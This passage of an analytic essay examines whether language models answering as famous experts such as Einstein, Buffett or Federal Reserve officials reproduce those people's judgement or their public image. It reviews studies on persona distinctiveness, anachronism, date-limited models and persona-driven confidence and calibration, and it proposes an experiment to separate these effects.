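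Superforecasters show that reputation can match accuracy when someone scores their forecasts from the start. But hardly any of them are famous as individuals. Their reputation belongs to the group and rests on questions that resolve within about a year. Nobody has tested them in the same way on the predictions that make hedgehogs famous, such as which country will break up in the next twenty years.

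## Whose judgement the model reproduces: the person's or the public image

Famous experts' reputations can be much better than their forecasts, so it matters whether a language model answering in an expert's name reproduces the reputation or the judgement behind the forecasts. The model predicts how documents continue, and a famous person's words appear in several kinds of document.

| Kind of text | Who writes it, and when | What a predictor can learn from it |
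|---|---|---|
| Papers, letters and dated forecasts | The expert, before the outcome | How the expert reasons, hedges and goes wrong |
| Interviews | The expert, answering someone else's questions, often after a success | Speaking style, and views simplified for the public |
| Biographies and profiles | Other people, after the outcome | Which decisions made the expert famous, told as a story |
| Collected quotations | Other people, often with no source | Short maxims without their conditions, some of them invented |
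| Fiction | Other people, at any time | A character that readers recognise |
| Chatbot impersonations | Language models, mostly since 2022 | How earlier models rendered the expert |

An expert's own writing can disagree with later accounts of what the expert thought. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, told a colleague in 1936 that they do not exist, and changed his mind again before his paper on the subject appeared. When physicists announced in 2016 that they had detected the waves, newspapers reported that Einstein had been right. A model's answer should express doubt if it continues his 1936 letters and certainty if it continues the newspaper reports.

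Quotations can circulate without their original context or any evidence that the person said them. Einstein's remark that God does not play dice comes from a 1926 letter to the physicist Max Born, in which he also called quantum mechanics imposing and attributed his doubts to an inner voice. The saying that insanity means doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results is also attributed to him, but nobody has found it in his writing.

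Suppose a user now types "You are Albert Einstein. Should physicists trust a proof that an AI system found in 2026?" Einstein died in 1955, so nothing he wrote can contain this question, and his own writing gets practically no weight in the sum over possible speakers. The documents the model can continue, in which somebody called Einstein discusses AI, all come from novelists, columnists, teachers and chatbots.

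Whether the model reproduces an expert's own judgement or their public image depends on the question as much as on the name. Einstein wrote at length about whether quantum mechanics completely describes reality, so a prompt laid out like one of his 1935 letters could lead the model to continue his own writing on that subject.

I think a capable model may be able to work out from Einstein's letters what he would have made of AI, even without a matching document, as a good historian could. The answer is then an estimate of Einstein's view, like the historian's. Such an estimate would normally come with reasons and doubts, which the instruction to speak as Einstein tends to remove.

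### Seventeen central bankers

The difference between describing a person to a model and giving it the person's own words can be measured. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that a few traits fit many people, and recommends giving the model a long life story or samples of one person's dialogue.

In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) simulated 17 of the 19 members of the US Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. They had GPT-4o mini condense 883 speeches, testimonies, press conferences and meeting transcripts from 2006 to 2026 into 24,333 one-sentence statements of a member's position. GPT-4o mini then answered as each member, given the member's official biography in its system prompt and up to five of the member's statements that best matched the question.

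Every persona answered the same 30 questions, such as whether the Federal Reserve should put low inflation ahead of maximum employment. A simple classifier then tried to identify which persona had written each answer. When a persona's prompt contained only a biography, the classifier was right 13% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, and it did worse than chance for five of the 17 members. When the prompt included three of the member's own statements, the classifier was right 48% of the time overall and at least 30% of the time for every member.

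This test shows that the personas differ from one another, not that they resemble the real people. An invented biography with a few eccentric opinions would also be easy to recognise. Helm and Dassori therefore ran a second test, in which the persona completed a statement by the member from its first half, and a classifier tried to tell the completion from the original. Converted to accuracy, their scores mean the classifier was right about 75% of the time with biographies alone and 62% with three statements. It was right 58% of the time when it compared two samples of the same member's real statements.

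That looks like very good imitation, but GPT-4o mini had written the one-sentence versions used as the "real" statements, so the same model wrote both sides of the comparison. The persona also had only half a sentence to finish. When it was given just the first tenth, the classifier's accuracy rose to about 78%, even with three statements in the prompt.

A larger written record did not make a persona more distinctive. Jerome Powell, who chaired the committee throughout the forecast test period, had 9,855 statements, but the classifier recognised his persona only about 30% of the time. Jeffrey Schmid of the Kansas City Federal Reserve had 83 statements, and the classifier recognised his persona 93% of the time. Chairs usually speak for the whole committee, so their words resemble everyone else's. Someone who asks for Powell's judgement may get the committee's instead, and adding more of his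 official speeches won't fix that.

### Reputation and rate decisions

Helm and Dassori then ranked 16 members by how hawkish their personas' answers were, meaning how much they favoured higher interest rates. They compared this with a ranking of the members' reputations based on news coverage. With three statements each, the rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For two members picked at random, the rankings matched on which was more hawkish about 82% of the time.

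An average of everything a member had said, with no persona, also scored 0.63. The news ranking reflects what members say over a career, so these officials' words and public image largely coincide, and a persona that matches one will largely match the other. The personas conveyed general values better than tactics, though people who want an expert's judgement are often asking about timing. Individual questions about a member's priorities had an average correlation of 0.30 with the news ranking, compared with 0.16 for questions about timing and tactics.

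The hardest test was to predict the committee's decisions at 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025. Before each question, the team gave the personas the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and only statements already public. The team then turned the answers into a hawkishness index and trained a classifier to use it to predict whether the committee would raise, hold or cut the rate.

| Method | Decisions predicted correctly |
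|---|---|
| Always predict "hold" | 47% |
| Classifier that sees only the economic data | 50% |
| Ask each persona to vote | 53% |
| Index built from the personas' answers | 69% |
| Predict the same decision as last time | 78% |

The index predicted policy decisions more accurately than the economic data did, but less accurately than the rule of repeating the last decision. That rule is always wrong when policy changes. Policy changed seven times, and the index was right on two of those occasions. It predicted none of the six cuts.

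The index did no better than always predicting "hold" at meetings after GPT-4o mini's training data ended in late 2023. The committee made all 11 of its rate rises before then, so the training data may have included reports of the decisions that the index predicted best. The rises may also have been easier to predict because inflation was very high. Helm and Dassori did not ask GPT-4o mini the same questions without a persona, so we can't tell how much of the 69% came from the members' words and how much from the model's general knowledge of how central banks react to inflation.

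They also report that the index leads the interest rate. Its correlation with the rate's level rises from 0.42 at the same meeting to 0.84 eight meetings later. They call this gap about three quarters, but the committee meets eight times a year, so it is about a year. We would expect such a lead even if the members had no foresight, because officials sound most hawkish while they are raising the rate, and the rate peaks only when they have finished. The index did lead by more than inflation figures alone did, so the members' words may contain some additional information.

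### Predicting what a particular person will say

A better test of whose judgement a persona conveys is to compare its answer with the person's own answer to the same question. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, did this with chief financial officers (CFOs) of public companies, who answer a quarterly survey run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. For each of 6,075 responses from 2002 to 2025, they told GPT-5.4 to play the CFO who gave it, on that date, and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The individual answers have never been public, so the model could not have memorised them.

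The prompt gave each person's name, job and company, along with up to 12 of their earlier scores. The earlier scores were the most useful information in the prompt, and they also kept the personas distinct. When the prompt contained only a CFO's name, job and company, the model gave nearly the same scores for each CFO. The spread of those scores within a quarter was only 26% of the spread among the real people, compared with 90% for CFOs with earlier scores.

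Graham and colleagues were predicting what CFOs would say, whether or not it was right. If a CFO is too optimistic, a good persona will be too. That is useful to a researcher who wants to replace a slow survey, but it's not what most people want from an expert. Part of the gain from the earlier scores is repetition, because the prompt told the model to lean on them, but its forecasts still carried information after the team controlled for the previous score.

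### A Buffett who buys Nvidia

The five investors that Kim and colleagues simulated in *GuruAgents* had no such first-hand record. Two of them, Edward Altman and Joseph Piotroski, are professors known for accounting formulas rather than for their own investments. Apart from the team's own scoring formula, the Buffett prompt relies mostly on the kind of source in the table's "collected quotations" row.

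The resulting agent repeatedly put its money into a few dominant firms such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Kim and colleagues consider this a sign that the prompt works, because it tells the model to prefer excellent companies and hold them for the long term.

Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, invested quite differently in the same quarters, from late 2023 to mid-2025. In its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it reported about 906 million Apple shares at the end of 2023 and about 280 million in mid-2025, and it listed no Microsoft or Nvidia shares. It also roughly doubled its cash and Treasury bills, to more than $300 billion. The agent and Buffett agreed that Apple was worth owning, but Buffett was selling most of Berkshire's stake.

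The comparison is not entirely fair. The agent could choose only from the NASDAQ-100, which excludes some of Berkshire's largest holdings, such as American Express, Bank of America and Coca-Cola. The prompt also required the portfolio weights to add up to 100%, so the agent could not hold cash. Raising cash was Berkshire's biggest decision of the period, so a faithful imitation of Buffett would probably have declined to build a portfolio under these rules.

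The prompt leaves out much of Buffett's judgement. It includes his advice to stay within one's circle of competence but doesn't tell the model which companies are inside his. In his letter for 1999, by contrast, he explained that he avoided technology companies because he could not tell which had a lasting advantage. The prompt also keeps his maxim about paying a fair price, but the formula's basic score weights valuation at 0.10 and return on equity at 0.28. The formula offers a bonus for "owner earnings", his preferred measure of a company's cash profit, but none of the tools in the prompt calculates that measure.

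The formula may not have chosen the shares. It scores every eligible company between 0 and 1 and sets each weight in proportion to the score. If 100 companies had an average score of 0.5, a company with a perfect score would get a weight of 2%, so the formula should spread the money widely. But Kim and colleagues describe a concentrated portfolio. Perhaps GPT-4o dropped most of the companies and kept the ones that sounded like a great investor's picks, or just the most famous ones.

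The headline growth of 42.2% is probably an error, as explained earlier. The agent's return per unit of volatility was 1.40, between the NASDAQ-100's 1.32 and the S&P 500's 1.47. These results don't suggest unusual judgement, whether Buffett's or the model's. The study is better evidence that a model can act on an investor's public image. Kim and colleagues list better measures of fidelity to the investor as future work, and Berkshire's filings would be a natural place to start.

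### Historical figures who know too much

A model playing a person can also draw on facts that the person could not have known. Bai, Peng and colleagues (*Concept Incongruence*, 2025) had four models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked them about US presidents. When the president took office after the person's death, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer only 19% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10%. Gemma 2 and GPT-4.1 nano hardly ever declined. One model, playing Marie Curie (died 1934), replied that she did not know who the 46th president was but would ask her husband, and then named Joe Biden.

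Role-play also made the models less accurate. All four answered perfectly when asked directly, but accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for three of them when they played a historical figure. Accuracy also fell when they played six living people, so confusion about death can't be the only cause. Bai and colleagues note that how a dead person's persona should behave is debatable, since some users would like Curie to comment on the present.

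Newer models still have this problem, and it isn't because they fail to notice the date. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) asked models playing 40 real and fictional characters whether they had heard of something outside the character's time or world, and separately asked a factual question about it that they could decline to answer.

| Model | Said the character would not know | Declined the factual question |
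|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 64% |

The models often gave the correct fact when answering as someone who could not have known it. Han and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which may encourage a model to pick an answer, so this might happen less often in open conversation.

A persona that draws on later discoveries is unrealistic, and it can also mislead users about its judgement. A user who asks "Einstein" whether anybody will ever detect gravitational waves is hoping for his reasoning, but a model that cannot exclude what happened after his death will answer from the detection announced in 2016. The answer will be correct, and the user may conclude that the persona has remarkable foresight.

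Withholding information from the model works much better than telling it what a character knows. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested characters in 480 invented scenes. In 11 open models, characters used speech they could not have heard at a rate 72 percentage points above chance. Giving the model only what the character had observed stopped this. But editing a prompt can't do the same for Einstein, because the model learned what happened in 2016 during pretraining.

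Instructing a model to write as if in the past doesn't solve the problem either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that such prompts gave unconvincing results with leading models. Depending on the model, up to 20% of outputs contained disclaimers, such as a 1914 writer saying he was not familiar with something "as of 1914". Further training on period text helped, but readers could still tell the output from authentic passages. The study concludes that only pretraining a model on period text guarantees freedom from anachronism.

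### Models that stop at a date

Several teams have now pretrained models in this way. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2026) describes a series of models with a new training cutoff each year. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) turned the series into chat models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They checked for leaks by asking each version to complete a list of US presidents, and none gave the right answer for an election after its cutoff. The 1999 version did answer "Obama" for the 2020 election, which may be a small leak. The check would catch only large leaks, however, because the models mostly repeated a familiar name. They also gave wrong answers for 16 of 83 presidents from before their cutoffs.

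The date-limited models are weak, which makes it hard to measure how much hindsight helps ordinary models. He et al. trained them on 70 billion tokens, while the small Qwen chat model used for comparison had 2.2 trillion. An automatic judge preferred the date-limited models' answers only 13% to 17% of the time. In a test that traded shares on company news, the date-limited model's return per unit of risk was 0.95 and the best comparison model's was 1.76. He et al. conclude that at least 54% of the apparent skill is real, and that the rest is a mixture of hindsight and the larger model's greater ability.

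The gap in ability between models with a date limit and those without is narrowing for recent cutoffs. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion dated tokens, come close to strong open models with no date limit. There is much less text for earlier periods. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) could find only 54 billion tokens, over 99% of them from library books. Their model scored 43% on an easy science test, while a modern model about half its size scored 77%.

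Keeping later text out of the training data is also hard. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931. An earlier version could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the full-sized version had learned of the United Nations. Some of this information may have come from modern introductions or footnotes in old books. The team also used Anthropic's Claude to judge the model's replies during further training, and one version began answering in lists, a modern habit.

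Later editors' notes cause the same problem in much older texts. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, selected 12,262 Chinese books composed before 1840, but one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. First-hand writing, like Newton's papers, often reaches us through editors, who may add hindsight as well as remove embarrassing material.

Liu's model also shows a drawback of a date limit when the subject is a person. Educated Chinese people had a second, "courtesy" name, which biographies usually give near the beginning. Liu asked the model to pick the right one out of four. It was right 82% of the time for people who died before 1800, but only 43% for those born between 1760 and 1800, who were adults well before the cutoff. This is because people write most biographies after their subjects die. A model with a cutoff early enough to exclude a person's legend may therefore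 contain very little information about the person.

The 1913 model would have no public image of Einstein to imitate, because he became world-famous only in 1919, when astronomers observing a solar eclipse confirmed his prediction that the sun bends starlight. But the model learned from English books and Einstein published in German, so it may also have seen little of his own writing.

Whether period models do better than commercial ones depends on the test. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 866 questions built from English texts of 1831–1930. Some ask for what a particular author would probably have written, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 on the origins of Western education in India. Talkie, the model with the 1930 cutoff, was best at assigning high probability to what such writers actually wrote. When the models had to write their own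 answers, commercial models did better, though none was fully persuasive. The benchmark deliberately excludes famous authors, so it doesn't measure how well a model imitates a famous person.

### What dated first-hand text can supply

If a user gave a current model all of Buffett's shareholder letters up to some date, instead of his name and a few maxims, the model would have his reasoning from before he knew the results. The experiments with central bankers and CFOs suggest that the letters would also make the persona more distinctively his. The persona would probably answer more often that it couldn't value a company.

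A text's date has to be the day it became public. Transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings, for example, come out five years after the meeting. When Helm and Dassori dated them by the meeting date, the accuracy of their index rose from 69% to 75%, because the personas could read discussions that no outsider had seen at the time.

Even correctly dated letters would not remove what the model learned in training, such as how Apple's shares performed, and they might make that hindsight easier to mistake for Buffett's insight. A date-limited model would avoid the problem, but a model that loses to a small chatbot more than 80% of the time is unlikely to analyse an insurance company well, whoever it is playing. For now, the practical solution is to use a strong model and ask only about events after its training cutoff.

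The letters are also selective, because Buffett wrote them for shareholders and chose which decisions to discuss. An investment he considered and rejected may never appear. Officials have even more reason to be careful in public. More generally, Underwood and colleagues question whether a model of the texts people wrote is also a model of their minds.

Some of an expert's results come from opportunities that nobody else has. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway bought $5 billion of Goldman Sachs preferred shares that paid a 10% dividend and came with the right to buy ordinary shares at a fixed price. A model with all of Buffett's letters could learn why he thought this was a good deal. But a user who asked it for investment advice that month would still have had to buy Goldman's ordinary shares on the stock exchange, and their price fell by more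 than half over the next two months.

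## Whether an expert persona raises confidence more than accuracy

A user who takes investment advice from a Buffett persona will probably use its stated confidence to decide how much to invest. Most experiments on personas measured accuracy but not confidence. If a name raised a model's stated confidence from 70% to 85% and left its accuracy at 60%, those experiments would find no effect, but the user would invest more and lose more when the advice was wrong.

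Two teams have measured both confidence and accuracy with an expert persona, though neither used a famous name.

### What a model expects of an expert

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school level to GPQA. The models answered ten questions at a time as an expert in the subject, a layman or a "randomly chosen person". For each persona, the study also collected an estimate of how many of the ten answers would be right.

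They then calculated overplacement, a term from psychology for overrating one person's performance relative to another's:

$$\text{overplacement} = (C_{\text{persona}} - A_{\text{persona}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}})$$

Overconfidence is average confidence, *C*, minus accuracy, *A*. Suppose a model with no persona expects to get 60% right and gets 50%, and when answering as the expert it expects 80% and again gets 50%. Its overconfidence is 10 points without the persona and 30 points with it, so it overplaces the expert by 30 − 10 = 20 points.

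All three models overplaced the expert and underplaced the layman. Llama 3 and GPT-4o also underplaced the randomly chosen person, while Claude 3 was roughly balanced. Accuracy was nearly the same for every persona, so almost all of the difference between personas came from confidence.

The prompts weaken this as evidence that an expert persona raises confidence more than accuracy. The team told the model "You are" an expert when collecting answers, but to measure confidence they described a person called A, an expert in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer, so the model was estimating somebody else's score. People who hold or are working towards a PhD in the subject get about 65% of GPQA's questions right, so an estimate of seven out of ten would be close for a real physicist. The formula would count it as a large error, because GPT-4o itself got only about 41% of the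 GPQA physics questions right.

Xu and colleagues showed that models expect experts to do well, which is true of experts. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that models are "easily manipulated by expert personas". A Buffett prompt raises the different question of whether a model also expects its own answers to be good when it answers as the expert.

A second experiment in the same paper assigned the model a race, gender and age group and asked it directly how many questions "you" could answer. Llama 3 and Claude 3 became underconfident for every group, GPT-4o stayed close to balanced, and accuracy again hardly changed. So a persona can change a model's own stated confidence, in this case by lowering it. The paper did not test the same wording with an expert persona.

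*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) also found that models' confidence depends on the character in the prompt, in this case when they judged how relevant documents were. Compared with the default, a careless personality reduced overconfidence, and so did an anxious one on every model except DeepSeek-V3. A conscientious personality made the models express more confidence. People probably picture a famous expert as conscientious rather than anxious, which gives some reason to expect an expert persona to raise a model's confidence.

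### Asking for confidence without the answer

When a model answers a question and rates its confidence in the same reply, the rating usually falls between 80% and 100%, however hard the question is. Xu and colleagues therefore use two separate prompts. One asks the model to answer ten questions, and the other shows it the same questions and asks only how many it can answer correctly.

They measured the result with expected calibration error. This sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Zero is perfect. Across nine sets of questions, the separate prompt cut the average error from 27 points to 14.5 for Llama 3, from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 and from 23 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper prints the averages for Claude 3 and GPT-4o the wrong way round, so its claim of a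 58% reduction for GPT-4o is really the figure for Claude 3. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.)

The most striking result came from testing GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong.

| How the team asked | Answers right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 31% | 87% |
| Ten answers, then an estimate of how many were right | 36% | 78% |
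| Confidence in a separate prompt | 36% | 25% |

The paper reports a calibration error of 6 points for the separate prompt here, which is impossible because average confidence was 11 points below accuracy. The measure counts every group's gap as positive, so it can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The method is still a great improvement, since it turned 56 points of overconfidence into 11 points of underconfidence. It also overcorrects on easy questions. Llama 3 got about 90% of the college biology questions right either way, but its calibration error there rose from 1.4 points to 17.1.

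Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging how hard the question is. Another possible explanation is that models have extra confidence in their own replies, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, and a separate prompt contains no reply. The same team asked for confidence explicitly in three different ways, and each time the assistant models were worse calibrated than their pretrained versions, so rewording the request is apparently not enough to fix the problem.

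Someone using a Buffett persona could borrow the method by getting advice in character, then asking in a new conversation, without naming Buffett, how often advice of that kind turns out well. Nobody seems to have tested this. The method gives one number for ten questions, so it estimates how many answers are right but not which ones. It also doesn't suit questions like "What is the chance that this company beats the market?", because the answer is already a probability.

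### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a forecast

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Philipp Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers put 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5, using 38 different prompts. One question was whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy, and another was whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the last of the models' training cutoffs, and the models received no news articles.

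When the prompt asked only for a probability, forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50%. Adding "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions" raised that average to 17.1 points but changed the Brier score (lower is better) by only −0.001. The persona seems to have made the forecasts more extreme without making them noticeably more accurate.

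But asking the model for step-by-step reasoning moved the forecasts just as far from 50%, to 17.2 points, and improved the Brier score by 0.011. A forecaster who learns something useful should move away from 50%, so bolder forecasts are not necessarily overconfident.

How much improvement would justify the extra boldness? A well-calibrated forecaster who says *f* has an expected Brier score of

$$f(1-f) = 0.25 - (f - 0.5)^2$$

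So if the forecasts are calibrated, the Brier score should fall by exactly as much as their average squared distance from 50% rises. The team published the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts for each prompt, which are enough to calculate that average. The third column of the table shows how much the Brier score would have had to fall to justify the bolder forecasts.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score if boldness were justified | Actual change |
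|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.4 points | – | – |
| Short superforecaster persona | 17.1 | −0.013 | −0.001 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 | −0.017 | −0.011 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | 15.9 | −0.012 | −0.011 |
| "Out of 100 similar cases", how many? | 15.2 | −0.010 | −0.014 |
| Update a prior by Bayes' rule | 19.9 | −0.027 | +0.030 |

About all of the extra boldness from the two prompts about base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) was justified, as was most of it from step-by-step reasoning, but very little of it from the persona. The Bayesian prompt produced the boldest forecasts and made them clearly worse, perhaps because the models copied the form of Bayesian reasoning and invented the numbers.

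The figures are noisy, with a standard error of about 0.005 on each estimated change. A simpler analysis in the same paper makes every prompt look about 0.005 better, in which case improved accuracy would justify nearly half of the confidence the persona added. The main analysis found no significant improvement from any prompt, including those about base rates. I think this is mild evidence that the persona added more confidence than knowledge.

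A second study tested combinations of prompts on the same questions and added two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. A longer superforecaster persona changed the Brier score by −0.002. The paper does not give the average distance of these forecasts from 50%, so we can't tell whether the persona also made them bolder. Asking for base rates and step-by-step reasoning together changed the score by 0.000, which is a reason to doubt that either had helped much in the first study.

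Two of the other prompts addressed boldness directly. One warned the models against overconfidence and left the average distance at 13.7 points. Another offered a $100 tip for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, shrinking to nothing at 50%. The tip raised the average distance to 16.0 points, less than the persona did, even though the persona's wording praised good calibration.

All four models had average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The models had little information to work with, so they had little skill for a persona to bring out. The result might be different for models given relevant news.

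Close agreement between personas can also create false confidence. In the euro-area simulation in *Prompting for Policy*, the personas gave nearly identical forecasts, yet for 2013 to 2023 their median forecast of the next year's inflation was wrong by 0.95 points on average. The human panel did about as badly, missing by 1.00 points on average, but its forecasts were spread six times as widely. A user who took agreement among a dozen simulated economists as a sign of certainty would be badly misled.

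### Two famous forecasters in a script

Lu came closest to testing famous names by having models write a script with Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, which made nearly all of the models' Brier scores worse. On another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each question opened, the script worsened the scores of 10 of the 12 models.

This appears to fit the idea that fame raises confidence without raising accuracy, but the calibration results are more mixed. With the direct prompt, most models were already overconfident about events they considered likely. OpenAI's o3 was fairly well calibrated with the direct prompt and less so with the script. The two Claude models became underconfident with the script, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time, which we would not expect if the names simply made models more confident.

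The script also differed from the direct prompt in ways unrelated to fame. It had to be under 150 words, while the direct prompt asked for reasons on both sides, base rates and a check of the final number. The direct prompt also told the model that it was a superforecaster, so the experiment compares a generic expert with two named ones and has no prompt without an expert persona.

### Correcting confidence against resolved questions

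A user can correct an overconfident persona without knowing why it is overconfident. The usual method is to collect its forecasts on questions that have since resolved, then fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, in

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *p′* the corrected one. This is called Platt scaling. If *b* is less than 1, it pulls forecasts towards 50%. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, for example, a forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A forecast of 99% becomes about 91%.

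Metaculus applied this correction to forecasts that AI systems made in its tournaments over two quarters. The Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. None of the 37 prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues compared with a plain prompt improved the score as much in their main analysis, though the questions and models were different.

As long as *b* is positive, the correction never changes the order of the forecasts. If a persona's forecast is higher for company A than for company B, it will still be higher afterwards. The correction can therefore help judge personas as well as fix them. If a name only stretched every forecast away from 50%, the correction would undo the stretching and leave the same forecasts as a plain prompt. Any remaining advantage over the plain prompt would be a real improvement in judgement.

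The correction has to be fitted separately for each persona and model, on questions the model could not have read about. Otherwise, remembered answers will make the persona look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too weak.

*REHEARSE* (2025) tries to improve calibration without resolved questions. The model plays a game in which it states its confidence, receives a reward from a scoring rule, and then uses that experience to rate new answers, with no further training. The paper reports cutting expected calibration error by up to 0.727 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would require confidence to be at least about 73 percentage points off on average to begin with, so the typical gain is presumably much smaller. A Buffett persona would probably have to practice in character, because its bias may differ from the model's.

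Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, searched for a better-scoring prompt by having a program invent and recombine 100 prompts, starting from one that opens "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job". Always saying 50% would score 0, and matching the Metaculus crowd exactly would score 38.8. With the original prompt, the small model GPT-4.1 nano scored −6.4, worse than always saying 50%. The better of its two new prompts raised that to 11.7. GPT-4.1 went from 15.0 to 21.5, and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve.

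Wilson measured agreement with the crowd rather than with what happened. When Metaculus later ran the new GPT-4.1 prompt on about 350 live questions, it earned 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the original prompt. A persona that seems to help in a test like Wilson's could also lower scores on live questions.

### How good AI forecasters are now

An expert persona can add less accuracy to a model that already forecasts well without one. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, which scores people and models on the same questions, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

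In Metaculus's comparisons on the same questions, professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In May 2026 the professionals were still ahead of every individual bot. If past progress continued in a straight line, models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The same kind of projection for Metaculus gives about June 2027.

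Lu reports a much larger gap, with scores of 0.0225 for the experts and 0.135 for o3, but the two figures are not comparable. The experts' figure is their median score across questions, the score for giving 85% to an event that then happens. The o3 figure appears to be an average, and the experts' average was 0.157. The experts also answered only some of the questions, so these results don't show whether they or o3 did better.

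Many famous experts would therefore forecast worse than a current model. The political experts in Tetlock's first study did worse than cautious extrapolation from recent trends, so a model that imitated them faithfully would probably forecast worse than it can. The most promising persona is a superforecaster, since superforecasters may still be slightly ahead of current models. Metaculus found little or no improvement from averaging the forecasts of different personalities, both in one tournament bot and in a trial of 30 questions.

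### The missing experiment

No published test seems to separate the effect of a famous name on confidence from the effect of the rest of the prompt. Kim and colleagues had agents act as famous investors, but the agents chose portfolios without giving probabilities, and the test covered only seven quarters. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) extended earlier tests of AI investors to as much as two decades, and most of the AI investors' reported advantage disappeared. Buying and holding the shares was consistently among the best strategies, and the AI investors clearly led on only one stock, Tesla.

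*InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests imitations of named investors, but it partly measures vocabulary. An answer in the manner of the hedge-fund manager George Soros loses marks if it replaces "reflexivity", his word for the way investors' beliefs change the markets they are about, with ordinary talk of economic cycles. A model could use the right word and still attach any probability to its answer.

The experiment would need at least five prompts, each followed by the same questions:

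| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| No persona | The question alone |
| Generic expert | "You are an experienced investor" |
| Famous person whose predictions somebody has scored | Ray Kurzweil or Rodney Brooks |
| Famous person with no such record | Warren Buffett or Nouriel Roubini |
| Invented name with a matching biography | An investor who does not exist |

All the questions would have to be unresolved when the models answer. Every prompt should be about the same length, include the same news and ask for the same amount of reasoning, since reasoning alone changed forecasts as much as a persona did. The persona should state the probability itself, which avoids the ambiguity in Xu and colleagues' design. Researchers could also remove the number from each answer and ask readers what probability the prose suggests. This matters because a Buffett persona might write with great assurance but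 give a cautious 60%, and many users would remember the assurance.

The three views predict different results. If a famous name leads the model to use better judgement, the famous names should beat both the generic expert and the invented one, even after correcting each persona's confidence. If it leads the model to imitate a reputation, the famous names should be more confident than the invented one but no more accurate, and the gap should be widest for people known for one celebrated call, such as Roubini. If it changes only the style of the answers, confidence and accuracy should stay the same.

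A change in confidence can be measured without waiting for outcomes, but measuring a change in accuracy requires outcomes and far more questions. In Schoenegger and colleagues' data, the difference between the persona's Brier score and the plain prompt's had a standard deviation of 0.114 per forecast. With that much variation, a test of one model would need about 1,000 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.01, and about 4,000 for a difference of 0.005. The questions would also have to resolve within months, so a question about whether a company will beat the market over the next five years would have to be about the next quarter instead, and Buffett is not famous for that kind of judgement.

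The prompt with the invented name is the hardest to write, because a model would recognise an investor who built Berkshire Hathaway under any name. The biography would have to describe an achievement of the same scale with different details. Researchers could then ask the model, in a separate conversation, whom the description resembles, and rewrite it if the answer is Buffett.
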